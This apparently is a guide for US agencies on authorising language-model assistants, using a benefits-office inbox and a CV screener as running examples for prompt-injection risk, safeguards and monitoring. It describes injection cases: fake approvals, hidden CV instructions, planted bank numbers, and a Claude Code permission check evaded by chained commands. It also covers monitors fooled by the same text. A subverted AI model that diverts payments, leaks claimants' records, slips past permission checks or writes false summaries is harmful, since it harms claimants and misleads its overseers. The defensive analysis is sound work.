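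If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of at least one success in a year is 52%, and the agency should expect a successful attack about every 16 months. If 0.1% succeed, the chance is 7%, and the agency should expect a successful attack about every 14 years. Testing could separate the two cases, but by the 3/N rule, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a success to support the lower figure. Their result would apply only to attackers like themselves.

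The weakest number in this estimate is the share of emails that carry an attack, which is an assumption. Web data provide a rough check. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. They searched for known phrases, so they will have missed attacks with unusual wording. Google started its own scan the same way and acknowledges the same gap. A benefits agency's inbox may also attract more attacks than an average web page, because people who write to the agency often want money from it and a few of them will be fraudsters.

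The table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

| Share of emails carrying an attack | Attacks a year | Yearly chance of a success if p = 1% | Yearly chance if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (the rate found on the web) | About 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 52% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 730 | 99.9% | 52% |

The value of p is also uncertain, partly because it depends on how the agency prepares the emails. In Khodayari and colleagues' own trials with 13 models, injections in web pages worked up to 8% of the time when the model received plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when it received the page with its structure intact.

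The 73 attacks are unlikely to be independent either. On the web, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. If most of the hostile emails are also copies of a few texts, the agency's chance of a year with no successful attack is higher than the formula gives, but so is its chance of several successful attacks at once. A fraudster who uses the assistant's replies to rewrite the next email would raise the risk further.

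Assessors who convert these figures into NIST's ratings can reach very different results depending on whether they consider one email or a whole year. Suppose p = 1%, the system faces 73 attacks a year, and assessors rate the impact "high". Someone is almost certain to attempt an attack. An assessor who considers a single hostile email will call harm "highly unlikely", which under NIST's tables gives a low overall likelihood and a low risk. Over the whole year, the chance of harm is 52%, so an assessor would call it "somewhat likely", and both the overall likelihood and the risk would be high. NIST tells assessors to state the period that a likelihood covers, and this may be the most important part of the assessment for a system that reads thousands of emails.

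### Assuming that the attack succeeds

An agency can avoid most of these difficulties by not estimating likelihood. Assessors instead assume that an injection will succeed and rate the risk by the worst action that the model's tools allow. This rule follows from David C's worst-case way of estimating impact. It also fits NIST's method, because assessors use only the risk table's column for high and very high likelihood, where the level of risk always equals the impact.

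For the benefits assistant, they would go through its abilities one by one:

| What the assistant can do | Worst result of a successful injection |
|---|---|
| Sort emails into queues | An urgent claim waits in the wrong queue |
| Look up any claim and reply to any address | The attacker receives many claimants' records |
| Change the bank account on a claim | The attacker receives the benefits, and claimants go without |

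These entries change only when someone changes what the assistant can do, which an engineer can check by reading its permissions. They don't depend on the number of attacks, the value of p or how testers count successes. David C passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, which is a simple way to spot the dangerous entries. The second ability breaks this rule, because a stranger who emails the agency isn't allowed to open other people's claims.

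Assessors can still underrate the risk if they look only at the list of tools. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but tamper with a decision within it. Without a defence, 17.0% of these attacks succeeded. A defence that restricted tool use lowered this only to 15.4%, because the attacks mostly used tools that the task required. In the benefits agency, a claimant might ask for a change of bank account and attach a document in which a fraudster has planted a different account number. The assistant would use the right tool on the right claim and still send the money to the wrong person. Assessors therefore need to ask what each permitted action could do if it were given false details.

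NIST treats the worst-case impact as a ceiling on the risk from a single system, but warns that the ceiling may not hold when the same harm happens repeatedly. One diverted benefit payment is a small loss for the agency, though not for the claimant. But an attack that works once may work on thousands of claims before anyone notices, so the worst case should cover everything the assistant could do in that time.

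### When to use each rule

An agency that assumes attacks will succeed treats a model that fails once in 10,000 attacks the same as one that fails half the time. If it used no other rule, it would have no reason to buy the safer model. It might also turn down useful systems because of events that will probably never happen. Similarly, if governments assumed that every clerk would take a bribe, they would employ very few clerks.

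The estimate is therefore the better tool for comparing models and for deciding whether a filter is worth its price. It also suits harms that are small and reversible, because large errors in the inputs barely affect the decision. Suppose a misfiled email wastes half an hour of the benefits agency's staff time. With 73 attacks a year and p = 1%, the expected loss is about 22 minutes a year. If both numbers were ten times higher, the loss would still be under 40 hours, so the agency can accept this risk without knowing either number precisely.

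For the ability to change bank accounts, however, the safer rule is to assume that an attack will succeed. An official might reasonably accept a 0.6% yearly chance of a successful attack, but few would accept 52%, and the agency does not have enough evidence to determine which figure is closer. The same rule suits harms that nobody can undo, such as a leak of claimants' records, and any system that attackers can probe repeatedly or copy and practise on.

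Many systems need both rules, because some of their abilities are harmless and others are not. The assessors can assume that an attack will succeed when they consider which tools the model should have, and then estimate how often the remaining, milder harms will occur. NIST suggests giving ranges instead of single values where the uncertainty is large. For the benefits assistant as proposed, the assessors could tell the official that they expect between 6 and 730 hostile emails in the next 12 months. The chance that at least one succeeds is between 1% and near certainty, and a successful attack could expose claimants' records and redirect their payments until staff notice.

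## Choosing safeguards that hold when the model is subverted

The official who receives the estimate for the benefits assistant will want to know how the agency can reduce the risk. Many products and techniques make a model harder to fool, but the most useful safeguards for authorisation are those that still work after someone has fooled it.

### What a compensating control has to achieve

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides the standard set of controls for each impact level. An agency that cannot apply one of these controls may use a compensating control instead. NIST's glossary entry for *compensating controls* requires the substitute to give "equivalent or comparable protection".

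SI-10, which requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, is the control that an agency cannot properly apply against prompt injection. A program can check that a date of birth is a date, but nobody can write such a check for an email to a benefits office, because a genuine email may contain almost any sentence.

NIST leaves the meaning of "comparable" to judgement. Since the attacker chooses the input, a sensible reading is that the substitute must also work whatever the attacker writes. A filter that stops 99% of hostile emails fails this test, while a database account that cannot change bank details passes it only for diverted payments. The same account may still let the assistant read and leak every claim, so the agency needs to state which harm each compensating control covers.

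### Making injection less likely

The usual defences are filters that remove hostile text, labels such as XML tags that mark text as untrusted, and training that teaches the model to rank the agency's instructions above anything in an email.

David C thinks marking can help. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can rephrase without limit. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

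In their tests of network agents, Shayoni and colleagues also varied how convincing the attacks were. In each test, the agent read a ticket, log or chat message and chose one tool. Half of the attacks used crude orders to ignore policy, and the other half used more plausible text, such as a fake approval from a manager. The table shows the share of tests in which the agent took an unsafe action.

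| Safeguard | Crude attacks | Plausible attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Safety instructions repeated after the message | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Message marked as untrusted | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second model call judges the proposed action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Code that blocks all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
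| Code that checks for a genuine approval | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Marking the message cut unsafe actions by more than three quarters with almost no downside, so an agency has little reason to skip it. But the benefit varied greatly between models. With marking, 48.75% of attacks still worked on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.25% on Llama3.1-8B. All three models tested were small and are now old, so the ranking of the safeguards is more informative than the exact percentages.

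Safeguards that depend on a model's response do not give comparable protection, and adaptive attackers have broken most of the published ones. They are still worth having as supplements because they reduce the number of incidents the other safeguards have to contain.

### Checking authorisation outside the model

The last two rows of the table show deterministic safeguards, which ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. The simpler one refuses every configuration change. It stopped 95% of attacks, and the rest must have used some other tool. But it also refused all 30 legitimate changes in the test, so a network team would soon switch it off.

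The better safeguard, which Shayoni and colleagues call a policy gate, treats the model's choice as a proposal. Before allowing a configuration change, it checks the organisation's change-management records for an approval, an open maintenance window and a change request number. It also checks that the tool, device and patch match the approved ones. If any check fails, it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs. A fake approval in a ticket has no effect because the gate never reads the ticket. The gate allowed all 30 legitimate changes.

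The gate blocked a proposal in 82.5% of the attacks, the same share in which the unprotected agent acted unsafely. The models were no harder to fool, but the gate stopped their unsafe proposals from being carried out.

The result holds only if the attacker cannot alter the approval records. If staff copied approvals from emails into those records, or the agent could write to them, the gate would let attacks through. The test also covered only single actions, not attacks that build up over several steps.

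The benefits agency could put a similar gate in front of changes to bank accounts. The code would allow a change only if the claimant had requested it after logging in to the agency's website. An email could then get the assistant to reply with a link to the login page, but not to move any money.

Ordinary code can also have faults. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes one from March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the agent joined several commands together, the permission check compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands. An agent can also get round such a list by wrapping a forbidden action in a short Python program. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer rules about resources, such as which folders the agent may write to, over rules about the wording of commands. Engineers can repair faults like the one in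 the permission check, so these faults belong in the plan of action with a normal date.

### Narrowing what the model can reach

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. If it sorts emails, it needs only the inbox. When the assistant has to consult a system, read-only tools restrict its access further, because they let it look up a claim but not change it.

Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, though. The agency also has to block outbound channels, the routes by which data can leave. Email is the obvious one, but the web-reading assistant could also leak documents just by opening a web address. Links in its answers can leak them too if someone clicks on them.

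David C passes on a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, it would make the benefits assistant much less useful. The agency can recover some of that usefulness by establishing who sent a message. A claimant who has logged in may see their own claim, so an assistant reading their message could open that one claim.

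Zhou and colleagues tested the privilege-drop rule with ELBA, a system in which the model acts by writing short programs and ordinary software refuses any step that would break the policy. The tests used 21 tasks in a simulated office chat service from the AgentDojo benchmark. Even without any policy, all the models resisted the benchmark's 105 attacks, so the team simulated a model that was completely fooled. Whenever part of the agent read hostile text, the team replaced that part's task with the attacker's instructions. The table gives the results of 735 runs per model.

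| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the rule | Attacks that succeeded with the rule | Tasks completed without the rule | Tasks completed with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The rule stopped every attack, but the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks. In a benefits office, staff would have to do the tasks the agent no longer finished. That may still be worthwhile if the alternative is having them do all the work.

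This drawback arises partly because an agent that has read one untrusted document can stay restricted for the rest of its session. *APPA* (2026) reduces the problem by having a separate branch of the agent read the document. The branch may return only an answer in a fixed form, so the main agent keeps its privileges. In tests with this and related limits, agents achieved between 64.2% and 91% utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

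### Six patterns for limited agents

Limits are easier to enforce if designers build them in from the start. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current language models, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent can do. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to apply this principle.

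| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile user can trigger an unsuitable action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Hostile text can change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
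| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | A document can get a false answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reading model can return false information |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Hostile text can change the content that the program handles |
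| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request can still distort the first step, such as a database search |

For CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or the dual LLM pattern. With map-reduce, the agency would give each CV to a fresh copy of the model that can only return a score, and ordinary code would sort the scores. An instruction hidden in a CV could raise that applicant's score but not lower anyone else's. If the agency put all the CVs into one prompt, a single hostile applicant could affect the whole shortlist.

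The patterns suit the benefits inbox less well. Plan-then-execute is designed for requests from a trusted person, but the inbox receives requests from strangers. The agency would have to decide in advance which actions each category of email may trigger, and have ordinary software carry them out.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, the system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the main example of code-then-execute. It combines two language models with an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Suppose a caseworker types, "Find the claim number in Mr Hale's latest email and send him the status of that claim."

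1. A privileged model reads the caseworker's request but never sees the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the claim number, looks up the claim and sends the status to Mr Hale.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which can read text but cannot use tools.
3. The quarantined model returns a claim number. The program refers to the number by a label, like x in algebra, and the privileged model never sees what it stands for. Nothing in the email can therefore add or change a line of the program.
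4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, which *SPA* (2026) describes as stating where the data came from and who may receive it. The claim number comes from an outsider's email. The status comes from the agency's database, and only staff and the claimant may receive it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares these records with the policy for that tool and refuses the call if they don't match.

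Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every claim to an outside address. The instruction may subvert the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can only return a wrong value. The program has no line that forwards every claim, so that attack fails.

A more carefully written email might make the quarantined model return another claimant's number. The program would then look up the wrong claim and try to send its status to Mr Hale. Keeping the email away from the privileged model doesn't prevent this, because the program is still doing what the caseworker asked. The policy check would block the message because Mr Hale isn't allowed to receive that claim's status.

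This protection makes the agent less useful. The privileged model plans without seeing the data, so it cannot handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks". The policies also block some legitimate actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In the office chat tests, Zhou and colleagues found that ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, and about 15% more when neither did.

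Garby and Zhou built systems that compete with CaMeL, so they had a reason to look for its weak points, but their results support the same conclusion. Garby's agent, which always enforces its rules, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Two of 1,296 attacked runs still went wrong.

The guarantee also depends on somebody writing the right policy. If the benefits agency required every new bank account number to come from a trusted source, CaMeL would refuse all changes that claimants request by email. It would accept a fraudster's number if the agency allowed numbers from emails. An accreditor should therefore read the policies as well as check that the system enforces them.

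### The Rule of Two

Agencies without the staff to build something like CaMeL may prefer a quicker test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces one with the example of an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which summarises the post, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

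- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An accreditor who has found the weakness to be permanent should treat the rule as permanent too.

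The first CV screener passes because it can only return a score, even though the CVs it reads are both untrusted and private. The benefits assistant fails because it has all three properties. The web-reading assistant that several agencies share also failed until its provider stopped it from opening web pages and searching internal documents in the same session.

The rule is easy to apply in a meeting, but it has gaps. Its accompanying diagram labels every combination of two properties "safe", which overstates their safety. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts summaries on an agency's website may have no access to private data, but an attacker could still use it to publish false advice in the agency's name. Meta says the rule aims only to avoid the most serious consequences.

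How well these safeguards hold also depends heavily on what counts as a session. If an assistant saves notes from a hostile web page on Monday and reads them on Tuesday while it has access to internal files, the attack has carried over into a new session. The system therefore needs to keep treating notes from untrusted text as untrusted in later sessions.

### People who approve too much

Several of these schemes fall back on a person to approve risky actions. That person may catch an attack that no rule anticipated. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* lists approval fatigue as a drawback of mandatory approvals.

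The benefits inbox shows why fatigue is likely. Suppose a quarter of its 2,000 daily emails lead to an action that needs approval. That makes 500 decisions a day, or about eight hours' work at a minute each. If 1 email in 10,000 is hostile and 1% of attacks succeed, only about one approval request in 250,000 will come from a successful attack. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would almost never be wrong, and would learn that reading is a waste of time, just as the weapons crews learned to ignore an alarm that was always red.

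Requests that are hard to read can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues describe a request from Claude Code to approve one long line that changed a configuration file, ran some tests and saved the results under a dated name. Few people could judge that line at a glance, and even fewer would try after dozens of requests in a day.

Agencies can let deterministic safeguards settle most cases and reserve human approval for a few serious ones, such as changes to bank accounts. With 20 of these a day, a reviewer would have time to telephone each claimant. The approval screen should take its facts from the agency's records, because a subverted model could write a reassuring summary of its own request. Ordinary code has to enforce the approval, so that the model cannot bypass it by claiming that someone approved the request.

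There is little evidence on how often tired reviewers approve an attack, so an agency would do well to measure this itself. It could add a few fake hostile requests to the queue each month and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve half of them, the approval step is not a compensating control for any serious risk.

### False answers

Limits on tools do not protect any of the model's answers, including its scores for CVs. An email can make the benefits assistant falsely report to a caseworker that the claimant has withdrawn the claim, and the caseworker may then close it. Neither a policy gate nor CaMeL would block this, because the caseworker is authorized to close claims.

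An agency can ask whether the attacker could get the same result without the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a hostile file can only trick the model into treating it as an invoice, and the attacker could do the same by sending a convincing fake invoice. In such cases the model adds little to the agency's existing risk.

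The CV screener is a harder case. Applicants could always lie about their experience, but an interviewer can check what they claim. A hidden instruction raises the score without adding any claim to check.

An agency can make false answers easier to catch. It can convert each CV to an image and extract the text from the image, which removes white text on a white page but not a visible hostile sentence. It can replace "score this applicant" with narrower questions, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, and require the model to quote the relevant line. Ordinary code can then confirm that the line is in the CV. For the benefits assistant, the agency could show caseworkers the original email next to the summary and require them to open it before closing a claim.

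Each of these measures uses up some of the time that the model was supposed to save. None of them works for a question that can be answered only by judgement, such as which of two applicants would do the job better. Where an agency relies on the model for such answers, it has no compensating control for a manipulated one, and the official has to consider the unreduced risk.

### Matching safeguards to NIST's controls

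Assessors work from the numbered controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), so they may never test a safeguard that matches none of them. The catalogue predates prompt injection, but it covers most of the damage limits reasonably well.

| Safeguard | Closest control | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Input filters | SI-10, information input validation | Poorly, because no filter can establish that free text is harmless |
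| Marking text, and training the model to rank instructions | None | These change the model's behaviour, which the catalogue doesn't cover |
| Least privilege and read-only tools | AC-6, least privilege | Well |
| Privilege-drop rule | AC-6 and AC-4, information flow enforcement | Well, if assessors check that access falls during a session |
| CaMeL's records and policies | AC-4 | Well |
| Blocked outbound channels | SC-7, boundary protection, especially its enhancement on preventing exfiltration | Well |
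| Policy gates and approval steps | AC-3, access enforcement | Well, if code outside the model enforces them |
| Logging | AU-2, event logging | It records an attack but does not limit it |

AC-6 applies to programs that act on a user's behalf as well as to the user. An assessor might wrongly mark the control as satisfied because the assistant runs with a caseworker's normal access. That access, though appropriate for a caseworker, is far too broad for software that takes instructions from strangers' emails.

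### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's control overlays are supposed to settle questions like these. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a set of controls selected for a particular technology and changed where necessary, with guidance on applying them. The overlays for language models and agents would show assessors how to apply AC-6 to an assistant that reads hostile email.

The work is running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it planned to publish drafts of an overview and the first overlay by the third quarter of that financial year (April to June). The volumes on generative AI, developers and agents would follow during 2026 and 2027, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 (NIST, 2026).

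On 20 October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name on the project page. The page still had only an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI. NIST had not published a draft for language-model assistants or agents.

NIST had prepared that outline for a January workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, a companion project that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of the outline's two examples is software that scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. Even so, the overlay may only partly meet the needs of an agency with a CV screener, because the outline covers models that forecast outcomes from past data, and NIST has assigned generative AI to a separate volume.

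Even so, the outline is the closest thing available. In its guidance on AC-6, NIST asks that models, like users, have only the minimum access rights. The outline also includes the SC-7 enhancement on preventing exfiltration and proposes AU-2. It does not list AC-4, the control that best fits CaMeL and the privilege-drop rule. NIST describes the list as incomplete, but leaving AC-4 out of the volume on agents would be a serious omission.

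NIST has published more on agents since the October update. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), posted on 27 October, is the second in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST released on 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The overlay team is matching an earlier edition to NIST's controls, so the new draft will probably influence the overlay for agents. The draft does not give assessors a set of controls to test.

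For now, each agency has to do its own tailoring. In the security plan, it can list the harms that a subverted model could cause and name the code that prevents each one. Assessors can test that code the way Zhou and colleagues did, by assuming that the attack has already worked. They can feed the system the worst tool call they can think of, as if the model had produced it, and check whether anything blocks it. This way, they don't need to write a clever hostile email.

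## Monitoring the system and reopening the decision

A test of the benefits assistant's safeguards shows whether they worked on the day of the test, but the authorisation may last three years. During that time, the agency depends on continuous monitoring, which means repeatedly checking a running system so that the authorisation is based on its current state.

Monitoring tools mostly look for new flaws and changed settings. A scanner compares the installed software with a catalogue of known flaws, for example, and another tool reports when someone gives an account more privileges. Neither would give the agency much information about prompt injection, because the weakness was there when the official signed and will still be there next month. But how easily attackers can exploit it changes, and so does how much they can reach when they do.

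| What changes | Would ordinary monitoring notice? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find better techniques | No, because nothing in the system has changed | Repeated attack tests that use current methods |
| The vendor replaces the model | Only if the agency records model versions | A check of the version, followed by new attack tests |
| Someone connects a new tool | Usually, as a change in settings or privileges | A comparison with the tools the official approved |
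| More data comes within reach | Often not, if the assistant's permissions stay the same | A regular count of what the assistant can open |

An increase in the data an assistant can reach is easy to miss. Suppose the assistant may read one shared folder, and a caseworker starts saving medical reports there. A successful prompt injection can now leak those reports, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

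FedRAMP uses "drift" to mean changes that move a system away from its intended and assessed state, such as altered privileges or different software. At the higher certification classes, providers check for drift every week or two. These checks should catch a tool added to the system, but a better attack technique is not drift because it doesn't change the system.

### Replacing the end date

NIST lets an official replace an authorisation's end date with ongoing authorisation, under a rule quoted in *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the software company Rise8. The official sets an authorisation frequency, reviews the monitoring results at that interval and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. If it is, the official acknowledges this and the system keeps running.

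Regular review suits a permanent vulnerability better than a fixed-term authorisation does. An official who signs a three-year authorisation in December 2026 may not think about prompt injection again until 2029. With quarterly reviews, the official would reconsider it 12 times in that period.

In NIST's guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, not constantly. FedRAMP prefers "persistently", which allows for gaps between cycles, and notes that federal policies have historically misused "continuous" in this sense.

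Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll describes it as one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework. It takes a lot of manual work, and the staff who do it are also handling new authorisations. Security teams, whose job includes preventing outages, sometimes ask for administrator access to applications they don't understand and could cause an outage themselves. As a result, officials tend to authorise a system for one to three years and review it again only when the authorisation expires.

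An agency that drops the end date and then neglects the monitoring is worse off than before, because nothing requires anyone to review the system again. The Department of Education's *Security Assessment and Authorization Standards* (2025) include criteria for leaving ongoing authorisation as well as for entering it. Any agency that uses ongoing authorisation for a language model would benefit from setting both kinds of criteria.

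### Continuous authorisation in the defence department

The US Department of Defense has a more demanding scheme called continuous authorisation to operate (cATO). ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) treats this as another name for ongoing authorisation. But the department's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), the memo that sets out the scheme, requires three abilities that NIST's rule on frequency does not mention. The system's staff must monitor all its security controls on a dashboard, respond to attacks in real time or close to it, and build their software through an approved development process. Scanning and patching alone do not count as responding to attacks. The authorisation has no expiry date and lasts as long as the staff keep meeting the required standard.

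Carroll traces the idea to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. In 2018 the unit obtained authorisation for its development process, which let its developers release tested updates without separate approval for each one. An agency could add an attack test to such a process and block any model version that fails. This works only if the agency decides when a new version goes live, because an update the vendor makes on its own servers never passes through the agency's process.

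The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* add automated alerts with thresholds the official has approved beforehand. If an alert exceeds its threshold, the security staff can start a review, and the department's chief information security officer may then revoke the continuous authorisation. The system can fall back on its ordinary authorisation if the official who granted it agrees. Every year, an outside team must also try to break into the system.

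Agreed thresholds and a fallback would both be useful for language models, but two other parts of the scheme fit them poorly. First, an applicant's existing authorisation must have no findings rated "high" or "very high". If assessors carried over NIST's severity rating for a flaw with no remedy, an assistant that can redirect benefit payments would not qualify. That is probably the right result, though it gives the programme a reason to argue for a lower rating. Second, the memo's examples of grounds for revocation include an incident caused by poor adherence to security practices, but an injection can succeed even when everyone has followed them. The list is open-ended, so the department could still revoke, but it would be better to name a successful injection as a ground from the start.

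### The Risk Management Construct

In September 2025, the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace static checklists with automated, continuous checks. It has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten tenets include automation, continuous monitoring and a focus on the controls that matter most. The change is smaller than the announcement suggests. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page diagram, maps the five phases onto the seven steps of the existing framework and places authorisation in the onboard phase.

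In the diagram, a watch officer also has the power to disconnect a high-risk system during operations. An agent compromised by an injection could do most of its damage within minutes, so someone on duty who can cut it off is more useful than an official who reviews it every quarter, though the officer can act only on what the monitoring detects.

More than a year later, it is still hard to tell how the Construct works in practice. In late 2025, AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* described a two-page outline and a graphic, and reported that the government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and its funding. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, wondered whether the change was just cosmetic, because the old framework's problem had been a lack of enforcement and support from leaders. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still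 listed the department's instruction on the old framework that November.

In 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced that the overhaul of the framework and the authorisation process was under way. According to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, Davies also wanted the department to "assume a level of compromise", which is sensible for a model that attackers will sometimes fool. In August, Carroll judged it too early to assess the Construct's effect. In November, Davies moved to the White House to replace its cyber director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*), so someone else may have to complete the overhaul.

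Before leaving, Davies signed the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September and tasks officials with defining data standards for continuous authorisation. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports a more relevant requirement. Parts of the department that use AI must check its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. If the benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, these checks will show when a new model version is worse than the last, but not when attackers have improved.

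### What to log

David C advises designers to work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want and what normal use looks like. They should then log enough to notice suspicious activity. For the benefits assistant, the agency could keep:

- each email exactly as it arrived, with its attachments and any hidden text
- the full prompt, the model version and the model's full output
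- every tool call, with details such as the claim, the account number or the address
- every call that failed or that a safeguard refused, with the reason

The agency should save more than the text a caseworker sees, because an attack written in white letters would otherwise be missing from the log. The logs will contain bank details and medical histories, so the agency has to protect them as carefully as the claims.

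David C recommends paying attention to failed calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the agency might catch them early. This helps less when attackers can practise on another copy of the same model and send the agency only the finished version. Many failed attacks also leave no failed call, because the model ignores the hostile text. But when a safeguard does refuse a call, the refusal is useful evidence. If the policy gate stops the assistant from changing a bank account, the model has either fallen for an attack or made a serious mistake, and someone should find out which.

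### Injected actions that look legitimate

A successful attack may produce no errors. The assistant acts as a confused deputy, using its own login and permitted tools. Suppose the log records that it read an email about a claim and then changed the bank account on that claim. A genuine request would leave the same entry, so software that looks for unknown users or forbidden commands would find nothing wrong.

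The agency can detect the difference only by comparing the action with what the claimant wanted. Ordinary code can do part of this comparison, as the policy gate's login check does. It can also raise an alert if several claims switch to the same account within a week, and count replies sent to addresses that belong to no claimant.

False answers are harder to detect because a misleading summary involves no unusual tool call. Staff could compare a random sample of summaries with the original emails. If they checked 20 of each day's 2,000 emails, they would have a 1% chance of catching any single manipulated summary, but they would probably notice a campaign that affected several hundred.

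Staff can't read everything in the logs, so the agency may want another language model to monitor them. Suppose this monitor catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless emails. At about 2,000 emails a day, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day. If 1 email in 10,000 is hostile, an attack would arrive every five days on average, and staff would have to check about 100 false alarms for each one.

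### When one model vouches for another

A monitoring model's output may also show nothing suspicious, and an agency might want to include that result in the evidence for its official. FedRAMP's definition of deterministic telemetry is a good test of whether the result belongs in that evidence. FedRAMP defines it as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and is a factual, reproducible observation of a system's state, configuration or behaviour. It adds that the outputs of generative AI are not a factual record of the system's state, and that providers must not use them to generate such telemetry.

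By this definition, a list of the assistant's permissions that ordinary code exports from the database is deterministic telemetry. On a reasonable reading, a log entry showing that the assistant sent a particular reply at 14:02 also qualifies. The assistant's explanation that the claimant had asked for the reply does not qualify, and neither does a second model's opinion that the reply was safe. The log can prove that the second model gave this opinion, but not that the opinion is correct.

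Although human assessors also make mistakes, the exclusion is justified even for a monitor that is right 99% of the time, because the monitor reads the same hostile text as the assistant and an attacker can write that text to fool both. Models also tend to fail on the same tasks, as Chen and colleagues found with web-browsing agents, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

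A fair compromise is to let a model's verdict start an investigation but never close one, because a false alarm wastes some staff time, whereas a false all-clear may leave an attack running for months. The official should rely on ordinary code and on people who have inspected the system to determine whether it is still in the state that the assessors approved.

### FedRAMP's advice on accepted vulnerabilities

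Agencies that rent a model through a cloud service receive monthly vulnerability reports from the provider. FedRAMP advises that agencies generally need to review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it or when a change in their own use or authorisation leads to a new risk assessment.

For most accepted vulnerabilities this is good advice. An agency may use dozens of cloud services, and rereading the same entries every month would take time away from new ones. For instance, a provider might accept an old encryption setting on one internal connection because a customer's equipment needs it. If the agency judged that risk tolerable in January and has changed nothing since, it is probably still tolerable in June.

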